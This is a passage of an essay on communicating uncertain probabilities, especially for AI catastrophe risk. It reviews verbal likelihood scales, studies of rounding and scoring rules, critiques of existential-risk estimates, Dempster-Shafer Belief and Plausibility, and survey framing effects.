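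The bands in Directive 203 overlap only at their boundaries, so every other probability has one term. The IPCC's bands are nested, so an event with a 0.5% chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely" at once. Wintle and colleagues point out that readers can't easily guess this. Someone who sees "unlikely" may reasonably infer that the chance is above 10%, because they would expect a lower chance to be called "very unlikely".

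The schemes also differ from each other. A 60% chance is "likely" to an intelligence analyst and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. "Unlikely" covers 20–45% for intelligence analysts, 0–33% for climate scientists, and 10–40% in the survey of AI researchers by Grace and her co-authors. Only chances between 20% and 33% are "unlikely" under all three.

The official bands also don't quite match ordinary usage. Both schemes place "unlikely" as far below 50% as "likely" is above it, but the modifier rule puts "unlikely" at about 15%, below Directive 203's entire band. When Wintle and colleagues asked people what "unlikely" meant without any context, the average best estimate was 22%, near the bottom of that band.

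Both schemes separate the likelihood of an event from confidence in the judgment. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. Mastrandrea and colleagues define confidence by the quality of the evidence and the degree of agreement, and ask authors not to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a numeric range alone, without a likelihood term, when there is enough information to give one.

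### Do readers follow the definitions?

Budescu and colleagues tested this by dividing their 223 readers into four groups. The first saw only the sentences, and the second could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's numeric range next to each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range within it.

Readers often misunderstood the terms when the text didn't give their numerical ranges. Their median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely", although the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as below 10%. A quarter of the participants took "very likely", defined as above 90%, to mean less than 70%. When the text included the ranges, the share of best estimates outside the official range fell from 53% to 41%. The median for "very unlikely" fell to 17%, still well above the 10% limit printed next to the term.

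The wording of the sentences may explain some of these errors. To balance the set, the researchers had rewritten four of the IPCC's sentences, and three of those contain double negatives, such as saying it is unlikely that storms "will not become more intense". A reader who loses track of the negatives could easily give a high number. But answers did not differ systematically between sentences with the same term, which suggests that the wording was not the main cause.

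A later study by Budescu and others in 24 countries found a similar pattern. According to Fordham University, the vast majority of participants took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Adding numbers helped most with the most extreme terms, doubling the share of correct readings.

Wintle and colleagues ran a similar experiment with sentences from American intelligence reports and the ranges in Directive 203. Each person gave a lowest, highest and best estimate of the probability the authors meant. The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the person's range and the official one by the total span the two ranges covered. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so someone who answered 1–15% had an overlap of 10 points out of 19 and scored 53%.

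| Where readers could find the official range | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
| In a table behind a link | 39% | 64% |
| In a box that appeared when they hovered over the term | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets after the term | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link clicked on it, and those who did clicked for an average of two of the eight sentences. Readers would probably consult a glossary at the back of a report on AI risk no more often.

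Even without help, these readers did better than those in the IPCC experiments. Wintle and colleagues suggest that Directive 203's separate bands are less confusing. Readers' estimates are also more likely to fall within its bands by chance. Their average best estimate for "likely", for example, was 73%, which is within the 55–80% band.

A reader who has just seen "5–20%" in brackets can get a good score by repeating it, so the word beside it may be unnecessary or even harmful. The *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely", "20% chance", "unlikely (20% chance)" and "20% chance (unlikely)". When "unlikely" came first, even with the number attached, people were more inclined to name outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell fairly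 evenly on either side of the correct one. Writers who use both should therefore put the number first.

Readers also give wider ranges when the printed range is wider. In the experiment by Budescu and colleagues, people who saw the IPCC's full range for "very likely" gave ranges about 23 percentage points wide, while those who saw a narrower version gave ranges 11 points wide. The researchers recommend fitting the range to the evidence for each finding, for example "likely (66–85%)" for one and "likely (80–90%)" for another, though the word then adds very little to the numbers.

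### Where the scale runs out

The IPCC's definitions are too coarse for rare catastrophes, even if every reader follows them. The lowest band, "exceptionally unlikely", runs from 0 to 1%, so it covers both a 1 in 100 chance and a 1 in a million chance. If the event would kill a million people, the expected deaths are 10,000 in the first case and one in the second.

Directive 203 has no term for anything below 1%. Its lowest band can also mislead, because an intelligence analyst who shared the engineer's 4% estimate would have to report "almost no chance" of a disaster with at least 40,000 expected deaths.

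Ordinary language has few words for very small chances, which limits the natural remedy of adding more terms at the bottom of the scale. In the studies that Mosteller and Youtz compiled, even "impossible" and "never" averaged 1%. The health review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* found that people took "rare" to mean about 10%. Going from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million in tenfold steps would take four new terms, all for chances smaller than the one people attach to "impossible".

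Wintle and colleagues consider reserving some words for chances of 0–5% or even 0–1%, but warn that people may struggle to remember or distinguish more than seven categories. Readers can understand a phrase such as "1 in 10,000" without a list of definitions.

People can also misread low-probability words in two opposite ways. Those who have to translate "very unlikely" into a number tend to put it too high, but those who have to picture the outcome may assume an "unlikely" event won't happen. A minister who reads that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely" could overestimate the chance or dismiss it, and the report's writer wouldn't know which.

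### Why people still choose words

The best reason to use words instead of numbers is to avoid making vague knowledge look precise. Budescu and colleagues explain that the IPCC chose words because scientists' probabilities can vary considerably and no single value sums up the uncertainty. A vague word allows for that disagreement, but readers add to the vagueness by interpreting the word differently. The IPCC can hardly have meant a probability below 70% when it called higher temperatures "very likely", but a quarter of readers understood it that way. A numeric range would also express the scientists' disagreement, and readers could see how wide it was.

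Kent disparagingly called his opponents "poets". They thought that a writer on such matters could convey only a general impression, and that fixed definitions gave language a bogus precision. Their best argument was that many readers are poets too, and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer conveys it. Kent accepted this and deplored it. The results for readers who never clicked on the table support the poets' argument, but readers who saw the range in brackets mostly understood the intended meaning.

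Words are also easier to produce. A writer for The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls Directive 203 "restrictive and cumbersome" and says that much of the best intelligence work happens in quick emails and phone calls. The writer adds that a customer who knows something is likely often doesn't need to hear whether it is "likely" or "very likely". That seems right for many everyday decisions, but it is less persuasive when someone is weighing a small chance of an enormous loss, because the decision then depends on how small the chance is.

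Words also appeal to forecasters for a less admirable reason, which is that they offer protection from blame. Kent thought that analysts half-consciously chose expressions that seem definite but absolve them of responsibility, including "serious possibility". That phrase would have looked acceptable whether or not Yugoslavia was attacked. A forecaster who writes "65%" can at least build a record that others can check. Wintle and colleagues note that vague words can make predictions less accurate as well as harder to check.

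These advantages mostly help the person giving the judgment, while the person receiving it has to act on it. This may explain why, in several experiments since the late 1980s, people on average preferred to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers. Researchers call this the communication mode preference paradox. In a survey on AI risk, experts give the judgments and policymakers receive them, so the format experts find most comfortable may not be the one policymakers need.

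Preferences can change with practice. Wintle and colleagues describe a trial from 2004 to 2011 in a Canadian intelligence unit, where an analyst named Barnes promoted adding numbers to the words, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, especially to percentages, which they feared would look scientifically calculated. Barnes, who was not a neutral observer, reported that staff grew used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them.

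## Do numeric probabilities carry information or only look precise?

Other analysts besides Barnes's staff have worried that percentages look too scientific. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, quote a question from a leading intelligence textbook about how a 6-in-10 chance differs from a 7-in-10 chance, "beyond greater conviction". If the doubt behind that question is justified, the difference between 60% and 70% is mostly noise, and a forecaster would lose nothing by rounding both to the same value.

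Vague wording can also mislead. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of toppling Cuba's government at about 30%. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were favourable.

### How much accuracy does rounding lose?

Friedman and colleagues tested the textbook's claim on 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 volunteers gave probabilities for 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The project randomly assigned them to work alone or in teams, gave a random subset an hour of training, and each year gave the top 2% the title of superforecaster.

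The researchers scored the original forecasts, moved each to the midpoint of its category, and scored them again. With three categories, 70% and 95% both became 83.3%. They tried the seven terms of Directive 203, seven equal bands, three bands like "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, and two halves, about as much as a phrase like "we judge" conveys. The table shows the average rise in the Brier score, so higher percentages mean a greater loss of accuracy.

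| Forecasters | Original Brier score | Directive 203 terms | Seven equal bands | Three bands | Two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, in teams | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Sorting forecasts into only two or three categories clearly loses information. The loss from Directive 203's seven terms is consistent but small, equivalent to a Brier score rising from 0.153 to about 0.154. The superforecasters' percentage losses look large partly because their original scores were so low. A 1% forecast for an event that doesn't happen scores 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the score to 0.005, about fifty times as much. The superforecasters' median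 losses were much smaller, at 1.7% for Directive 203 and 10.2% for seven equal bands.

Real readers would lose more from words than the table suggests, because the test assumes that they take each term to mean the midpoint of its official band. In the experiment by Wintle and her co-authors, readers without help put only 59% of their best estimates anywhere inside the band. But the project never randomly assigned people to answer in words or numbers, so we can't tell from the data whether someone asked for a word would have thought about the question differently.

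Rounding to seven categories still made forecasts detectably less accurate on 42% of the questions, and region and topic were weak predictors of which questions these were. The forecaster's skill mattered more. An average superforecaster could reliably use about 11 categories, while the researchers' regression implies about four for a typical forecaster outside that group. Part of this gap may be statistical, because small losses in accuracy are easier to detect in people who made more forecasts.

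Education, numeracy and thinking style predicted almost nothing once the researchers controlled for accuracy, but an hour of training helped, and so did working in a team. Kent's "poets" therefore have less reason to avoid numbers than they might think.

The results most relevant to catastrophic risk are for forecasts between 0 and 14%. Rounding these to a single value made superforecasters' scores 86% worse on average. Across all forecasters, it made scores 3.4% worse on average, but the median change was a 0.5% improvement. Under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the median improvement was 7.5%. Many ordinary forecasters probably gave estimates too close to zero, so their fine distinctions between small probabilities made their scores worse overall.

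### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Forecasters mostly give round numbers, even when they may give any percentage. In the tournament, 49% of forecasts were multiples of ten and 25% were other multiples of five. A forecast of 40% usually means "about 40%", so it would be a mistake to treat it as different from 41%.

People may state small probabilities more exactly than middling ones. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2022), in *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations*, studied answers to the Health and Retirement Study, an American survey of older people. About half of the respondents rounded less near 0 and 100 than in the middle of the scale, and only about 5% did the opposite. Each person's rounding was fairly stable over the years but differed between questions about health, money and the wider economy. Giustinelli and colleagues suggest replacing each answer with the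 interval it probably stands for, so that a habitual rounder's 40% might become 35–45%.

An answer of 50% may not be meant as a probability, because people also say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, found suspiciously many answers of 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The excess appeared when people could write in any number and disappeared when they chose from explicit options. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, treat the excess 50s as expressions of ignorance and propose a way to redistribute them over the scale.

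*Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) reports a later survey of 1,020 people. They gave their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then said whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know. People who had answered 50% were more likely to say they didn't know. The probabilities given by people who then said they didn't know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, so they contained less information about the risk.

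Using words instead of numbers does not solve this problem. In an experiment with 1,202 people, *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) found that the bump was larger with words alone than with numbers or with words and numbers together.

People who know little about a risk can also give estimates that sound modest. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a huge eruption within 50 years. The friend knows little about volcanoes, thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure of anything, and says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 0.007%, roughly 700 times lower. A survey on AI catastrophe could easily collect such answers, and nobody could distinguish them from a 5% given by someone who had studied the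 question.

### Why scores barely register errors in small probabilities

The average forecast in the tournament came 76 days before its question closed, and every question had an outcome. Friedman and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence about forecasts several years ahead. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have a further problem that would remain even if we learned the outcomes tomorrow.

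If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that even a perfect forecaster can't avoid, and (f − p)² is the part added by the forecaster's error. A forecast of 20% when the true probability is 2% adds 0.18², or 0.0324. A forecast of 1% when the true probability is 0.1% adds 0.009², or 0.000081, which is 400 times less. Both forecasts are ten times too high. If the event would kill a million people, the second forecast still implies 10,000 expected deaths when the correct figure is 1,000.

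The logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, is better at detecting errors of this kind. It penalizes the first error only about 23 times as heavily as the second. But it treats errors in opposite directions unequally. It penalizes saying 0.1% when the truth is 1% about twice as heavily as saying 1% when the truth is 0.1%, and a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

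Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, use a thought experiment to show how hard an overestimate can be to detect. One forecaster always states the true probability, and another does too, except that she never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An evaluator would need around a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better on the logarithmic score, and around a trillion on the Brier score.

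Those enormous numbers assume that the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and about a thousand questions on events with true chances below 1% would be enough. An evaluator could also check calibration directly. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters and none happens, the forecasts start to look too high, because correct forecasts would produce that result only about 5% of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore overstate the case when they call such errors empirically undetectable. But for AI extinction, nobody has even 300 comparable events to test forecasts against.

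### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can sensibly put probabilities on unique events. They object to governments acting on estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that reasonable people could not reject. They consider three ways to justify a probability and argue that none of them works for this risk.

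An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from past accidents among similar drivers. Forecasters call a set of comparable events like this a reference class, and human extinction caused by AI doesn't have one. The extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution are poor substitutes, because they are no evidence of whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Even plentiful data may not produce a reliable probability. Extrapolating from more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, titotal gets a 3 in a billion chance that terrorism will wipe out humanity within 50 years, but warns that a slight bend in the curve would make that chance a thousand times smaller.

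Defenders of forecasting reply that wars lack a clean reference class too, yet forecasts of them can be useful. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the crowd's probability that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before the invasion. This is a good argument against refusing to forecast unusual events, but it supports extinction estimates less well, because forecasters of the invasion had many earlier wars to draw on and could update on satellite pictures of troops.

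Without past cases, forecasters could still estimate a probability from a reliable model. Nobody has seen a giant asteroid hit the Earth, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts because the physics is well understood. With AI, the unknowns are technological progress and how people will govern the technology. Some researchers have tried to estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions tenuous and note that these estimates leave out the question of control.

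Splitting a problem into steps can make an estimate less accurate. In 2015 Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by assuming he had a 50% chance of surviving each of several stages. Silver probably went wrong by ignoring how closely the stages were related.

The usual reply is that anyone who recommends a policy relies on a model, stated or not. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but they have no formal model for that judgment either. Readers can fairly ask how large they think the increase would be. A number would help other people see where they disagree with the judgment, though it would not make the judgment better founded.

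That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, while three quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The public's answers are several orders of magnitude lower when people fill in "1 in X" instead of a percentage. The forecasters' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, and Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the numbers mainly reflect how much different groups worry about AI.

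However, people can worry about an event they consider unlikely. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a 2005 survey in which public health experts mostly gave about a 10% chance that a dangerous flu would begin to spread efficiently. Technology experts gave higher probabilities, perhaps because they saw the health experts' concern and assumed that the danger was likely. The health experts had good reason to be concerned even at 10%, because they expected the flu to kill about 15% of those infected. Without the number, an outsider could not have known that their alarm came from the flu's severity.

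The tournament's resolved questions partly test these judgments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI later made on four benchmarks, while specialists gave 24.6%. This is probably a reason to revise any low estimate of the risk that depends on slow progress. But accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risks, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

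A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised a different problem, that AI risk has no natural baseline without human effort. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids by assuming that nobody tries to deflect them. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling it as part of making a good product. Two experts who agree about the technology may give different probabilities because one expects governments to step in. Question writers could reduce this problem by stating what respondents should assume.

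Narayanan and Kapoor add that the errors probably don't average out. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. Forecasters who fear an infinite penalty may also lean towards the top of their range. A bias of one percentage point hardly affects a 40% forecast, but it makes a 0.01% risk look about a hundred times larger. Even a mistaken 1%, multiplied by billions of lives, could seem to justify stopping AI development.

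Bias could also run the other way, as the superforecasters' surprise at AI progress hints. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this but put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and they recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. Another reader asked whether governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. That seems right, since a bias of unknown size is a reason to consider a wide range of probabilities, including high ones.

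Narayanan and Kapoor did not try to quantify probabilities in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They called a risk "speculative" if further research might show that it is zero, and argued for resilience, meaning the ability to cope with whatever happens. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider speculative, is uncertain in much the same way. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. The AI Futures Project concedes that AI is the harder case but considers the difference one of degree.

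It also compares the dismissal of speculative risks with early March 2020, when some people thought the prediction of a COVID pandemic rested on too many unproven assumptions to worry about. One alarm that proved correct is weak evidence about alarms in general, but the comparison does show that waiting for a well-founded probability can be harmful. In 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan still argued for resilience in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. The two sides now seem to disagree less about how good the numbers are than about what a government should do without good ones.

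### Belief and Plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants experts to say how much they don't know. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe, and Lohn thinks this single number conflates several questions.

He imagines that you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. What are the chances of rolling a star?

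- Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6. Lohn calls this Belief.
- One of the three sides you have seen has a star, so a reasonable estimate of the probability is 1/3.
- Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are definitely blank. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 4/6.

An expert's view of AI catastrophe can also be written as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Written this way, the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief equals C. Plausibility equals 1 − N, which is everything the evidence against has not ruled out. Lohn calculates probability as C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance.

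By that formula, a probability of 0.25 can represent very different views. An expert at [0.25, 0.75, 0] believes she knows everything relevant and thinks the catastrophe fairly unlikely. Another at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] has almost no evidence either way, and his Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. Lohn also considers a study in which a sceptical group put the probability of catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. The sceptics might hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is, and differ only on the case against it and how much they know. Lohn does not think the groups actually held these views, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

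Lohn combines the estimates of two independent experts by multiplying them. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe and the other 20%, and both assign the rest to no catastrophe. Their agreement on catastrophe is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, and their agreement on no catastrophe is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68. The remaining 0.29 is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and scales up the rest, which gives 0.03/0.71, or 0.042, for catastrophe. Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance. The results depend heavily on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%.

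| What the rest of each expert's certainty means | Belief and Plausibility, Dempster's rule | Belief and Plausibility, Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | 0.32 and 1 | 0.32 and 1 |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | 0.042 and 0.042 | 0.03 and 0.32 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but the analyst considers each expert only 30% reliable | 0.078 and 0.58 | 0.076 and 0.59 |

In the first row, the combined Belief is higher than either expert's because both add evidence for catastrophe and neither offers any against it. If the experts are relying on the same articles, multiplying would count the evidence twice, so in that case Lohn uses a form of averaging called logarithmic pooling.

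### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief that people revise as evidence comes in, and they see no need for a separate measure of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the three hidden sides can give each an even chance of having a star. The expected number of stars is then 2.5, and the probability of rolling a star is 2.5/6, or 42%. Her ignorance shows in how much that figure would change if she turned the die over. She also needs a single probability to act on, because a Belief of 17% and a Plausibility of 67% aren't enough for her to decide whether to take an even-money bet on a star.

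Lohn could fairly answer that the 42% depends on an assumption about the hidden sides, and that a policymaker who sees only the 42% can't tell. But his formula for probability is hard to defend. He says that, from a Bayesian perspective, ignorance amounts to a prior of 0.5. If the expert at [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] split his ignorance evenly, his probability would be 49.9%, not the 25% that Lohn's formula gives. The formula would also give a probability of 100% for an expert at [0.15, 0, 0.85], who has modest evidence for catastrophe and none against.

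The rules for combining experts' judgments can also give absurd results, as Lohn acknowledges, citing the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. In a case of the kind Zadeh described, one expert is 99% sure that the first AI disaster will come from deliberate misuse, and another is 99% sure that it will come from an AI escaping control. Each gives the remaining 1% to an ordinary accident. Dempster's rule discards everything they disagree on, which makes an accident certain. Multiplying ordinary probabilities as if the experts were independent gives the same answer, so the problem is more with this way of combining judgments than with Belief and Plausibility.

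Even Judea Pearl, a frequent critic of Dempster-Shafer theory, grants that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn says that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities because analysts have had less practice with them, and that their main purpose is clearer communication. He advises policymakers to keep asking for a probability, and then to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against. Those two questions are useful even if nobody applies Dempster's rule to the answers.

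### Asking for a range

A simpler way to record ignorance is to ask for a range of probabilities, which philosophers and statisticians call an imprecise probability. For the die, the natural range runs from 1/6 to 4/6, the same two numbers as Belief and Plausibility. Lohn warns that the numbers can differ once the judgments of experts who disagree are combined.

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) already works this way. Under *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis* (2018), experts give a probability or a range. Those who find that hard can choose one or more of nine bands, or all nine (0–100%) if they are completely uncertain. For *Inactivation of indicator microorganisms and biological hazards* (2021), an assessment of ways to make animal by-products safe, experts had training and nearly five weeks to give ranges for 52 combinations, and the organisers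 encouraged them to write down their reasons. The experts had laboratory data on many of these questions, which people estimating AI catastrophe do not have.

A range also solves the "fifty-fifty" problem by letting respondents answer 45–55% if they think the chances are about even and 0–100% if they don't know. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) makes the same case for intervals on survey scales.

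Suppose the engineer who put the chance of a million deaths at 4% gives a range of 1–10%. The expected deaths are then at least 10,000 to 100,000. If a precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 0.5%, the whole range supports it. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, the range alone doesn't show whether to take it, and officials also need her best estimate. They should ask her for it directly rather than derive it from the range. Treating the ends of her range as Belief and Plausibility gives [0.01, 0.9, 0.09], which Lohn's formula would convert to a probability of 1.1%, little more than a quarter of her 4% estimate.

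## How far can wording move a numeric answer about AI risk?

Wording can change an answer much more than Lohn's formula changed the engineer's. The Forecasting Research Institute ran public surveys alongside its 2022 tournament. The median probability respondents gave for human extinction by 2100 was 5% with one version of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another.

Survey results can also differ because the questions cover different events, which is not a framing effect. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said that earlier work had defined AI risk as anything from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*). His team spent about six months writing definitions. The 5% and the 1 in 15 million both refer to human extinction by 2100.

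### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

The first survey asked 912 college graduates for percentages. The institute then surveyed the same group again and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". It gave them ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | First answer divided by second |
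|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

Among 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270.

The public's estimate of 2% for AI looked reasonable at first because it fell between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. Karger first thought that his team could have just asked random people on the internet. He now says that the second survey should make people hesitate before taking the 0.38% or the 3% as correct.

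The cause of the drop is unclear. The second survey changed the answer format, added the examples, and went to people who had already answered once. Someone who sees a question again, now beside a list of very rare events, may conclude that the researchers found her first answer too high. A cleaner experiment would randomly assign new respondents to four groups, only two of which resemble what the institute tried.

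| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | Median of 2% for AI | No such group |
| "1 in X" | No such group | Median of 1 in 30 million for AI |

If the examples matter most, people who see them should give tiny estimates even when they answer in percentages, but if the format matters most, people who answer in the form "1 in X" should give tiny estimates even without examples. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* also suggested trying "1 in X" with only common events as examples, such as a die landing on five. That would show whether people react to having examples or to how rare the examples are.

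Some evidence suggests that the examples partly shaped people's answers. When the institute removed the least likely ones, several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. But people can also give tiny answers when asked for a percentage. The public's median estimate for human extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

Karger suggests that people who pick the lowest number available may be badly calibrated, or may only be trying to say that the risk is very low. He recalls a podcast in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about the risk of human extinction from AI and put the chance at perhaps 15%. If people can use both "15%" and "1 in 30 million" to mean "I'm not very worried", neither number is much use in a cost-benefit calculation.

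Some respondents may also have misread the format. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) reports that almost 30% of participants in Germany and the US could not say which of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 is the largest risk, while 20% failed the equivalent question with percentages. A person who thinks a bigger X in "1 in X" means a bigger risk would type a huge number to express alarm. College graduates probably make this mistake less often than the general public, and the mistake seems unlikely to explain most of a 600,000-fold drop.

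### Would experts be as easy to move?

The announcement of the tournament's results started an argument about this. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, thought the format had probably affected the participants less than the public, because most of the experts already held considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities.

The reader who had raised the problem agreed but pointed out that even a much smaller effect would be very large. If a change of format lowered the experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000 and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 1 in 260,000. Both risks would look tiny, and the gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

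The tournament's participants were able to use very small percentages. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. For AI extinction by 2030, the superforecasters' median was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million. The percentage format itself therefore probably didn't keep their estimates for 2100 above 0.1%. But forecasters can calculate asteroid risk from a record of past impacts, and without such a record they may rely more on whatever numbers are in the question.

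Participants were also hard to persuade. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, but Karger hesitates to attribute the drop to persuasion. People with such firm opinions may also have firm numbers, or they may equally have a firm opinion such as "unlikely, but worth worrying about" that they could express as 3% or 1 in 10,000.

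When Karger gave the interview in September 2024, the institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, it seems sensible to follow his advice to check whether a conclusion based on these numbers still holds when 3% is replaced with 0.3%, and to add some extra uncertainty for how the question was asked.

### Dates that move by decades

Wording clearly affects AI researchers' forecasts of dates. Grace and her co-authors randomly assigned their respondents different versions of many questions. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents gave the probability of reaching it within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

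Grace and colleagues calculated that people given fixed years put a 50% chance of such machines 34 years away, while people given fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. Only the second group's forecast makes such machines more likely than not within 20 years. The survey's widely quoted date of 2047, 24 years after the survey, combines the two groups, so it would have been different if more people had received one version. Fixed years also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Perhaps people who see a list ending at 50 years infer that the event could be a long way off, though the survey can't show that this is why their dates are later.

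In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues compared nearly the same two formats on questions whose answers were soon known, such as the dollar's value in Russian roubles on a certain day. They recruited 1,147 people online. In the probability format, people spread 100 points over ranges of values. In the quantile format, they gave five values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling at or below.

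| | Probability format | Quantile format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Share of the variation in accuracy in those two surveys that accuracy in the three between them explains | 17% | 66% |
| Consistency among six questions (Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the highest) | 0.06 to 0.56 | 0.54 to 0.76 |

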